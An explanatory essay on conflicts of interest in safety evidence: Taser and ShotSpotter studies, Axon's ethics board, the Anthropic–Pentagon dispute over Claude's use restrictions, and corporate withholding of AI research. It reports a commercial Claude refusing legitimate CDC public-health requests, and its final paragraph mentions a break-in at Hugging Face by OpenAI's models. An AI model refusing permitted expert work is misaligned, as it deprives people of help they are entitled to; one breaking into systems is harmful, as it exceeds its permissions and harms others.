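Affiliated studies found the Taser safe about 1.7 times as often as the other studies. The paper's conclusion describes them as "nearly 18 times more likely" to do so, but that figure is the odds ratio. It is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.1 to 150.1, because only one affiliated study found harm. If a second had done so, the odds ratio would have fallen to 8.4. The affiliated studies' conclusions about safety were also firmer, with 16 of the 23 calling the device "not harmful", compared with seven of the other 27.

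As with drug trials, the gap does not prove that money changed anyone's conclusions. In some company-funded studies, researchers shocked healthy people on the back, far from the heart. In some of the studies that found danger, researchers shocked anaesthetised pigs very close to the heart, and pig hearts develop dangerous rhythms more easily than human hearts do. The first design makes harm less likely to appear and the second makes it more likely, but neither closely resembles the arrest of a frightened man who has taken drugs. The company may also have been less likely to publish studies that found harm. No regulator had a full set of results, so nobody could check for missing studies as researchers did with antidepressants.

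Azadani and colleagues relied on what authors disclosed, so they would have counted any study with hidden company ties as unaffiliated. That probably would have made the two groups look more alike.

The team may also have had a stake of its own. One member, Byron Lee, had led a 2009 study linking the introduction of Tasers to more sudden deaths in custody, and that study is among the 50. The team reported no conflict of interest and no outside funding, and the reviewers did not know the hypothesis, which gives some protection against bias. The team also raises the possibility that some unaffiliated researchers were earning money as expert witnesses against the company, but could not establish whether they were.

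### Injuries and deaths

More than half of the unaffiliated studies also concluded that the Taser was safe, so the evidence would still be divided without the company-linked work. Lee's study compared police forces before and after they adopted the weapon. According to an article by the same research group on HMP Global Learning Network, the rate of sudden deaths returned to its earlier level after the first full year, and injuries to officers did not fall. This kind of comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in policing at the same time.

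Research led by William Bozeman, an emergency doctor, points the other way. After a small study of volunteer police officers found no harmful effect on the heart, his team reviewed 1,201 cases in which police had used a Taser on a suspect. Wake Forest Baptist (2012) announced that the team had found no apparent cardiac complication, even when the probes had landed across the front of the chest. This partly answers the objection that volunteers are unlike suspects. The review is good evidence against a common danger, but it may have missed a rare one. If one use in every 1,000 stopped someone's heart, a sample of 1,201 would still contain no such case about 30 per cent of the time, and only some of the 1,201 uses had probes across the chest, the cases that matter most.

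Also in 2012, the cardiologist Douglas Zipes described eight people who had lost consciousness after a Taser shock, and argued that the device can cause cardiac arrest. Zipes had been a paid expert witness against the company. The company objected to his fees and replied that a few cases could not establish the cause. The first objection applies equally to the researchers the company paid. Eight cases can show that a shock may cause cardiac arrest, but not how often it does.

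### What does "97 per cent accurate" mean?

ShotSpotter, from a company now called SoundThinking, uses networks of microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. In 2021 the company hired a consultancy, Edgeworth Analytics, to audit the system. Edgeworth reported that it was 97 per cent accurate, with fewer than 0.5 per cent false positives. The audit relied on errors that police customers had reported to the company, so an alert that drew no complaint counted as correct.

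Officers who respond to an alert and find nothing usually can't tell whether they arrived too late or the sound was a firework. They have little reason to report a mistake. If 200 of 1,000 alerts were fireworks and the police reported four of them, an audit that relied on police reports of errors would find an error rate of 0.4 per cent when the true rate was 20 per cent.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined the same system that year. It counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, about 9 per cent. ShotSpotter replied, with some justification, that this did not reflect on its accuracy, since a gunman can leave without dropping a cartridge case and officers may fail to record what they find. But a city deciding whether to renew a contract still needs to know what its officers achieve by answering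 the alerts.

Doucette and colleagues (2021), in the *Journal of Urban Health*, compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect of the technology on gun homicides.

| Who asked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth, for the company | Alerts and missed shots that police reported as errors | 97 per cent accurate |
| Chicago's inspector general | Alerts after which police recorded evidence of a gun crime | About 9 per cent |
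| Doucette and colleagues | Gun homicides in counties with and without the system | No significant effect |

All three results can be true at once. The company advertised the first, which depends on complaints from its customers and is the least informative about people who live near the microphones.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon's outside advisers raised a similar objection to accuracy claims about face recognition. The company set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI products for the police. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out the terms. The board's 11 members included lawyers, computer scientists and former police chiefs. They had no power to approve or block a product, but Axon promised to consult them before launching any product that raised ethical concerns.

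Axon chose the board's first members and offered each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Some declined the fees or gave them away. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board and helped write its report. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

The board's members had better access than most outside researchers. They questioned engineers in detail and reported that Axon had never refused them information. They had to keep products in development secret but could speak freely once Axon made a product public. If Axon dropped a product, its details stayed confidential, so the public might never learn of the board's most useful advice.

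Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited to join the board declined, partly because of the secrecy agreements. In an open letter to the board in April 2018, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute called face recognition on live body-camera video categorically unethical. It also argued that the process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities.

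The board's 2019 report was less absolute. The board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and that it worked less well on women, young people and people of colour. It said the technology should not be deployed until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across such groups. The board left open whether its use could be ethical even if it met those conditions.

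The members dismissed claims of "99 per cent accuracy" as meaningless without details of how far away the face was in the test, how good the light was, and whether the camera was moving. They preferred to discuss two kinds of error separately. A false positive matches an innocent person to someone on a list, while a false negative misses someone who is on it. Reducing one usually increases the other. A few false matches may be acceptable in a search for a missing person, but in a search for a violent fugitive, a false match can send an officer who expects a fight towards an innocent person.

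The board asked Axon to commit not to proceed with developing face-matching products. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, agreed only that the company would not commercialise them on its body cameras "at this time" and said the technology deserved more research, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product at the time, so accepting the advice meant giving up a possible future product but no existing sales. Smith later wrote that police agencies had wanted the feature, so this was still a real concession. The board also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on licence-plate readers.

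### The armed drones

Axon's plan to put Tasers on drones was a harder test for the board, which spent more than a year considering it. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

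Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to be installed in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras to help direct them. The board had never considered that use. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without first consulting the board, a step Axon's principles required.

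Nine of the 12 members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had before. They objected that it had bypassed them and was proposing the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, later led the work on grading audits of AI companies.

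Smith denied exploiting the shootings. He argued that the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Announcing a weapon years before it exists gives the public a chance to object, and the public did. Four board members had also thought the narrower trial worth running. But Smith's argument was not a reason to announce the drone before consulting the board, whose members were already preparing a public report.

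Axon paused the project but did not abandon the idea. In April 2023 it wrote that it was exploring "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for security forces. By September 2023 it had not shipped any Taser drones.

Axon also estimated from a *Washington Post* database that police could probably have used a drone in place of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings, and that adding a better handheld Taser might avert up to 72 per cent. It did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it. The database is public, but nobody can repeat the calculation without Axon's criteria for judging each shooting. Smith was more careful in the company's 2025–2026 annual report, where he wrote that deaths from gunfire between police and public had fallen nearly 10 per cent from their peak, but that it was too early to claim Axon's products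 were the cause (Axon (2026)).

### A new council and a new trial

In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent. Its "champion" inside the company was Jeff Kunins, then Axon's chief product officer, whose job was to get products made and sold (TMCnet (2022)). The council reviews a limited number of early products each year. A year after its creation, The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports had disappeared too. Axon has since published the council's 2023 year-end report.

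Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, with a trial by police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras, and the system compared their footage with watch lists of 7,065 people. The officers did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later. *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. Smith wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research since 2019, that the technology had become significantly more accurate, and that the company had drawn on its new council's advice. He also promised that the system would be set to avoid false matches, even if it missed some people on the lists.

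A limited trial that keeps matches from officers on the street is a sensible way to learn about errors. Friedman agreed that a pilot was a great idea but complained that this one lacked transparency and public deliberation. He wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations that had convinced it the technology was ready, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The old board had required equal performance across groups, but Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Without the evaluations, outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy still differs between groups.

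Axon also declined to say who supplied its face-matching software. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the supplier as Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an assessment pointed to possible demographic bias, though the British Standards Institution had also assessed the company and given it a mark of trust. In Edmonton, a fault stopped all matching for a week. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had started without her approval, while the police said they only had to send her an assessment. The police were expected to report on the trial before taking the technology further.

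### Reports written by AI

Axon also sells Draft One, which uses a language model to turn body-camera audio into a draft police report. Such a report can affect whether someone goes to prison. Research on errors in these reports would need to compare the AI's draft with the version the officer submitted. An investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that when a report contains a falsehood or biased language, no record shows whether the officer or the AI wrote it.

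EFF campaigns against police surveillance and signed the 2018 letter to Axon's board, so it was not a neutral investigator. But it worked from Axon's user manuals and records from dozens of police agencies, which others can check. If EFF is right, the product's design prevents the most useful safety study of it, no matter who funds the study. Axon's old board had urged the company to make its products easy to audit.

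Axon has meanwhile moved towards analysing events as they happen. In October 2026 it announced Guardian, a set of features that includes an alert when an officer's recording camera picks up signs of a conflict. A person then watches the live video and decides whether to send help. This is narrower than the surveillance planned for schools, since the officer's camera must already be recording. In the same announcement, Axon (2026) cites its advisory council as a key part of responsible development, but does not say what the council advised about Guardian or whether Axon changed anything in response.

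### What advisers could and could not do

The old board could influence Axon through persuasion, publicity and resignation. Persuasion worked as long as the advice was easy for Axon to follow. Resignation led Axon to pause the drone project, but it also ended the members' access to the company's engineers and plans. The members had valued that access partly because it let them warn legislators about products before the police bought them.

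Losing the board did not visibly hurt Axon's business, as revenue rose from $1.19 billion in 2022 to $2.78 billion in 2025. Police forces evidently did not make the board's approval a condition of buying, though sales might have grown faster with the board in place.

An adviser can tell a company that its evidence is inadequate, but only someone with power over the sale can make the company wait for better evidence. The members recognised this limit early. In 2019 they called on governments to regulate face recognition because companies could not be left to regulate themselves entirely. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the members who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop".

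The board's advice was still useful to outsiders because the Policing Project kept the reports on its own website after they disappeared from Axon's. Anyone can therefore compare the conditions the board set in 2019 with what Axon disclosed when it began the Edmonton trial.

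## Can a military client change an AI developer's safety work?

Police forces kept buying from Axon after most of its ethics board resigned. The US Defense Department, a far larger customer, objected to the safety rules of one of its AI suppliers and tried to bar the company from all military business. Two courts have since examined the dispute, so outsiders know an unusual amount about what each side wanted.

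### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public knew little about the terms until *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept had sued to obtain. Many of the papers were heavily redacted.

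The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of tools the department now runs on its classified networks. All four agreements also provide for data sharing between the company and the department. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that under the terms, engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing.

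Such close contact could improve safety research. If a model fails in a military exercise, its developer can learn of a fault that ordinary customers could never have reported and try to fix it. But the developer may not be free to publish what it learns about its own model.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin recounts the relationship in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the lawsuits that followed. Anthropic was a willing supplier. By January 2026 its terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations,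 but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was largely a safety finding. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The case against mass surveillance rested only partly on a safety finding. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended,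 a claim that an expert could test. It also argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, a question on which an AI company has no special authority.

The defence department answered that the law already sets the limits and that the government decides how to act within them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI services contract. His strategy also treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

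Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin observed that the department was threatening to treat the company both as a danger and as essential to national security.

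Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

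### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
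| Why the department acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, the government abandoned much of its original case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still claimed that the department could not trust Anthropic, based largely on the company's public statements. Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech.

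According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But it held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deceptive sabotage in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

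On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department moved classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's estimate that about 90 per cent of this work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. Users of Maven, a military system supplied by the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier. Michael said they liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He had argued for removing Anthropic, so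 his report of satisfied users is weak evidence about the models. He also said the department had been wrong to depend on a single model, whoever made it, and that point holds whichever model users preferred.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to Fortune (2026). The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI was taking over his company's business, so his description alone is not enough to judge the safety layer.

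Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI probably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. The clause alone would not show how much freedom OpenAI gave up. A contract could permit all lawful uses and still let the developer run software that blocks certain requests. It could also list prohibited uses that are already illegal, which would add little. To compare OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic rejected, a reader would need to know who operates the safeguards, who can switch them off and what happens when the two sides disagree about the law. The Intercept has obtained one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks and was still waiting in September for the other companies' contracts.

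Google's position had changed more over time. It signed one of the four agreements seven years after staff protests ended its Pentagon drone work. Some employees still objected to the department's conduct, and in March 2026 a group from Google and OpenAI filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They acted in their personal capacities, opposing their employers' client and supporting a competitor. That gives their objection some weight, though it isn't evidence of how many colleagues agreed.

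### Models altered for the client

Claude Gov differs from the Claude that the public uses. Judge Lin describes these differences, which neither side disputed:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see |
| Power to intervene | In some cases | None |
| Usage policy in January 2026 | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with the two disputed prohibitions |

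A military client has already changed the safeguards around a model. Some such changes make the product better. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Disease experts have good reasons to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger, and refusals that protect the public could have hindered their public health work. Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model to its needs.

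The changes also reduce what the developer can learn. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts or see the risk scores, so it can't study how people misuse Claude Gov or how often the model fails in practice. The usage policy was only a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so the company might never have found out if an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance.

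Military work could weaken the safety of a developer's commercial models. The developer might carry over methods for reducing refusals from the military version to the commercial one, or lose interest in safeguards that an important client dislikes. Neither the differences in Claude Gov nor the contract dispute is evidence that this happened at Anthropic, which kept the stronger safeguards on its commercial product while selling the government a version without them.

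### Uses that published tests do not cover

A safety test result applies to the system the researchers tested. Suppose a developer attacks its commercial chatbot 200 times and gets harmful help once. The model itself may have produced ten harmful answers, with a separate filter blocking nine of them. A government version with the same model and no filter would then give harmful help ten times as often as the published result suggests. An authorised analyst might need some of those answers, so the higher rate is not necessarily a fault, but the published figure would be wrong for that version.

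The differences can also make a government deployment safer than the public product. An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that it did not let users build agents or connect the models to their inboxes, so a published warning about agents that misuse email would matter little there. The platform's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are "government-tuned", which could mean anything from added military vocabulary to fewer refusals. Readers would need to know what was changed to judge whether the commercial models' safety reports still apply.

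Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, its staff and outside cloud companies run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of people and with earlier results. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work. These tests are more independent of Anthropic than its own published research is, and they probably resemble the intended use more closely.

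The department's tests may still leave out harm to people outside it. It has less reason to measure how many uninvolved Americans appear in a surveillance system's output than to check whether Claude summarises intelligence correctly. Outsiders don't know whether it has taken that measurement, so this is only a judgement about its incentives.

The two sides also had different parts of the evidence about autonomous weapons. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and where the model tended to fail, but could not observe it in military systems. The department knew the missions and the rules of engagement. When Amodei said Claude was not ready and Hegseth wanted no limit beyond the law, an outsider could not tell whether they disagreed about the model's error rate or about how many errors were acceptable.

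A developer could narrow the gap by repeating its published safety tests on each government version and releasing the results, with dangerous details removed. Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act excludes defence, so European law will not require this for military systems.

### The price of displeasing the client

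Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. The company told the California court that the government's full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that yearly average. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the damage in a lawsuit, but it is clear enough how the measures could cause it, since Hegseth had threatened Anthropic's trade with every company that supplies the military.

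A government client can have much more power over a firm than its share of the firm's income suggests, because a state can also affect the firm's other customers. A warning threshold of 10 or 15 per cent of fees does not measure that power.

Some of the harm came before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The threat later shrank. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court the Section 3252 designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work. The government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos,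 the company's new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

The effect on other developers is harder to establish. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks. Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared similar treatment. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, later complained about the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "uncertainty to contractors". These groups had taken Anthropic's side in court, and a stated fear is not evidence that anyone has withheld a finding. Courts also have nothing to examine when a researcher quietly decides not to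 run a test.

The lesson for a cautious developer depends on which court it believes. If the government was punishing criticism, as Judge Lin found, a company may object in private but risks punishment if it publishes its objections. That would directly discourage safety research whose results embarrass a military client. If the government was responding to a refused contract term, as the appeals court found, a company may publish what it likes but faces heavy consequences for acting on the results.

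The appeals court's reasoning also bears on ordinary safety work. Anthropic argued that it had no hidden switch for disabling Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department will need new versions. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Developers routinely make models safer by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Under this reading, a client that wants those requests answered may be able to treat that training as a security risk. Bot Mutiny reports Judge Henderson's warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

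The unpredictability of AI models supported arguments on both sides. Amodei cited it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that this could justify excluding the supplier. A developer that publishes careful evidence that its model is unreliable might therefore help justify its own exclusion, while a less candid competitor with a similar model would not.

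A military client can hold even a question against a developer. In his memorandum, Michael objected that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Judge Lin noted that the government's record did not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality of the task or something else. A question about Claude's ability would have been a normal safety inquiry, since a developer cannot investigate how its model performed without asking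 what people did with it.

### Who should decide?

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a company can keep a safety commitment under pressure from a powerful client. It refused despite a deadline, an explicit threat and rivals ready to take its place. Its record is less impressive overall, because it gave up most of its original restrictions during the same negotiations. It had also publicly defended the two it kept, so abandoning them would have been embarrassing, and a commitment unknown outside the company might have been easier to drop.

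Defence officials object to a private supplier having such power at all. The America First Policy Institute, a research group, backed the department in court. Writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Unlike an elected government, Anthropic does not answer to voters for the use of force. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

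That argument is persuasive about who should command an operation, but less so about who should say whether a model works. An aircraft maker that warns an air force not to fly above a certain speed is reporting a limit of the machine, and the air force would be unwise to treat the warning as a political challenge. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was partly a warning of this kind, but the company put it into a contract as a prohibition, which made it look like an attempt to set policy. The company also joined it to an argument about surveillance law that was an attempt to set policy.

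Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute disagrees with both sides, arguing that developers should not judge the risks of their own products. On that view, it matters little that Anthropic said no and its rivals said yes, because in each case the public depended on a company's private assessment. The dispute gives her considerable support, since neither Anthropic nor the department had to show its evidence about autonomous weapons to anyone without a stake in the contract. However, an independent tester would need access to the model, which the developer controls, and some knowledge of the missions, which the client controls.

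A developer could also give up its veto and let the department decide, but publish the tests that led the developer to think the model was not ready. Legislators and voters would then know what officials had been told before they went ahead. This would answer the objection that suppliers are setting policy, but it would not protect the developer if the California court is right that the government acted to punish public criticism.

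## What do AI and security firms hold back?

A developer that wanted to publish the tests behind its doubts about autonomous weapons would need approval from its own managers and lawyers, and perhaps from the client. Any of them can block a finding without outsiders learning that it existed. Unlike with antidepressants, no regulator holds a full set of results for AI or cybersecurity companies, so outsiders mostly learn about withheld findings from leaks, lawsuits and former employees.

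### How a finding fails to appear

Managers at many technology companies review research papers before publication. They may catch errors and protect trade secrets, but they can also soften or block an unwelcome conclusion. Lawyers can act earlier by advising researchers not to collect data that might reveal harm. Non-disclosure agreements keep employees from describing results the company has decided not to release. Researchers may also censor themselves, which leaves no record. For example, someone who has watched a colleague's paper stall for months may pick a less awkward topic.

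These pressures exist in many industries, but classification is specific to government work. Officials classify information when they decide that releasing it would damage national security, and a person who reveals it can go to prison. A company can release a former employee from a non-disclosure agreement but can't declassify its client's secrets. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids American officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials obey, because they can't read the classified documents.

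Security clients can control unclassified findings too. A standard clause in American defence contracts forbids the supplier from releasing unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause exempts work that both sides agreed in advance to treat as fundamental research. University laboratories can often negotiate this exemption, but a company testing its own product on a military task would probably find it harder to get.

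Private agreements can be nearly as restrictive. In a 2024 open letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, current and former employees of frontier developers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. OpenAI had recently dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It said it had never taken anyone's shares back, but the threat of losing them can still keep people quiet.

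### Publication review at Google and OpenAI

In 2020 Google began an extra review of research on "sensitive topics", according to documents that Reuters obtained that December. A senior manager reviewing a paper on content recommendation systems told its writers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the instruction as evidence that public relations staff influence the tone of company research. They also quote Google's statement that it released more than 200 papers on responsible AI that year, though the count doesn't include any papers that went unpublished.

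In the same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract the work. Google said that she had offered to resign unless it met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased.

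An ordinary reviewer might raise Dean's objection, and would normally ask for revisions. The paper had co-authors outside Google and appeared in March 2021, so readers could judge the criticism for themselves. If all the researchers had worked for Google, the company might have been able to stop publication.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had tightened its publication rules again. Current and former researchers described a six-month wait before they could publish "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and another about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look hostile. DeepMind replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company said it did not block papers on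 security flaws.

Much of this was meant to protect ideas from competitors, a normal commercial aim that has little to do with safety. The two blocked papers are more relevant. If the employee was right, DeepMind withheld one result that would have hurt a rival and another that would have hurt DeepMind itself. That is less self-serving than hiding only its own faults, but users of both products still lost useful information.

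Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded their research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that a company putting AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. That is a reasonable view of how the company should respond to job losses, but it doesn't justify withholding estimates of them.

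Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, also cited publishing constraints as one reason for leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He said that some constraints were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. His account is more persuasive because he did not object to review in principle.

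### Data that Meta's researchers did not collect

The Meta employees who complained to Congress about virtual-reality research alleged that evidence had been deleted. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, they also said that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using the devices, to avoid regulatory concerns. The leaked documents show that staff had worried since 2017 that children were lying about their ages to use products designed for older people.

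Meta said that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. That argument has some legal basis, because American law restricts the collection of data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Meta also said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

The same law gives a company a reason not to find out how old its users are. For a service aimed at a general audience, the duties apply once the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so a researcher who records children's ages can create a legal obligation for the company. Meta's lawyers may have given competent advice, but it would still have left the public knowing less about the risks to children.

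Earlier leaks concerned data that Meta did collect. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research that included evidence that Instagram harmed some teenagers' mental health. Meta replied that newspapers had misrepresented the research, since on 11 of 12 problems, all except body image, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Such self-reports are weak evidence of whether Instagram helps or harms, but parents might have wanted to know all 12 results before a leak forced the company to discuss them.

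### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

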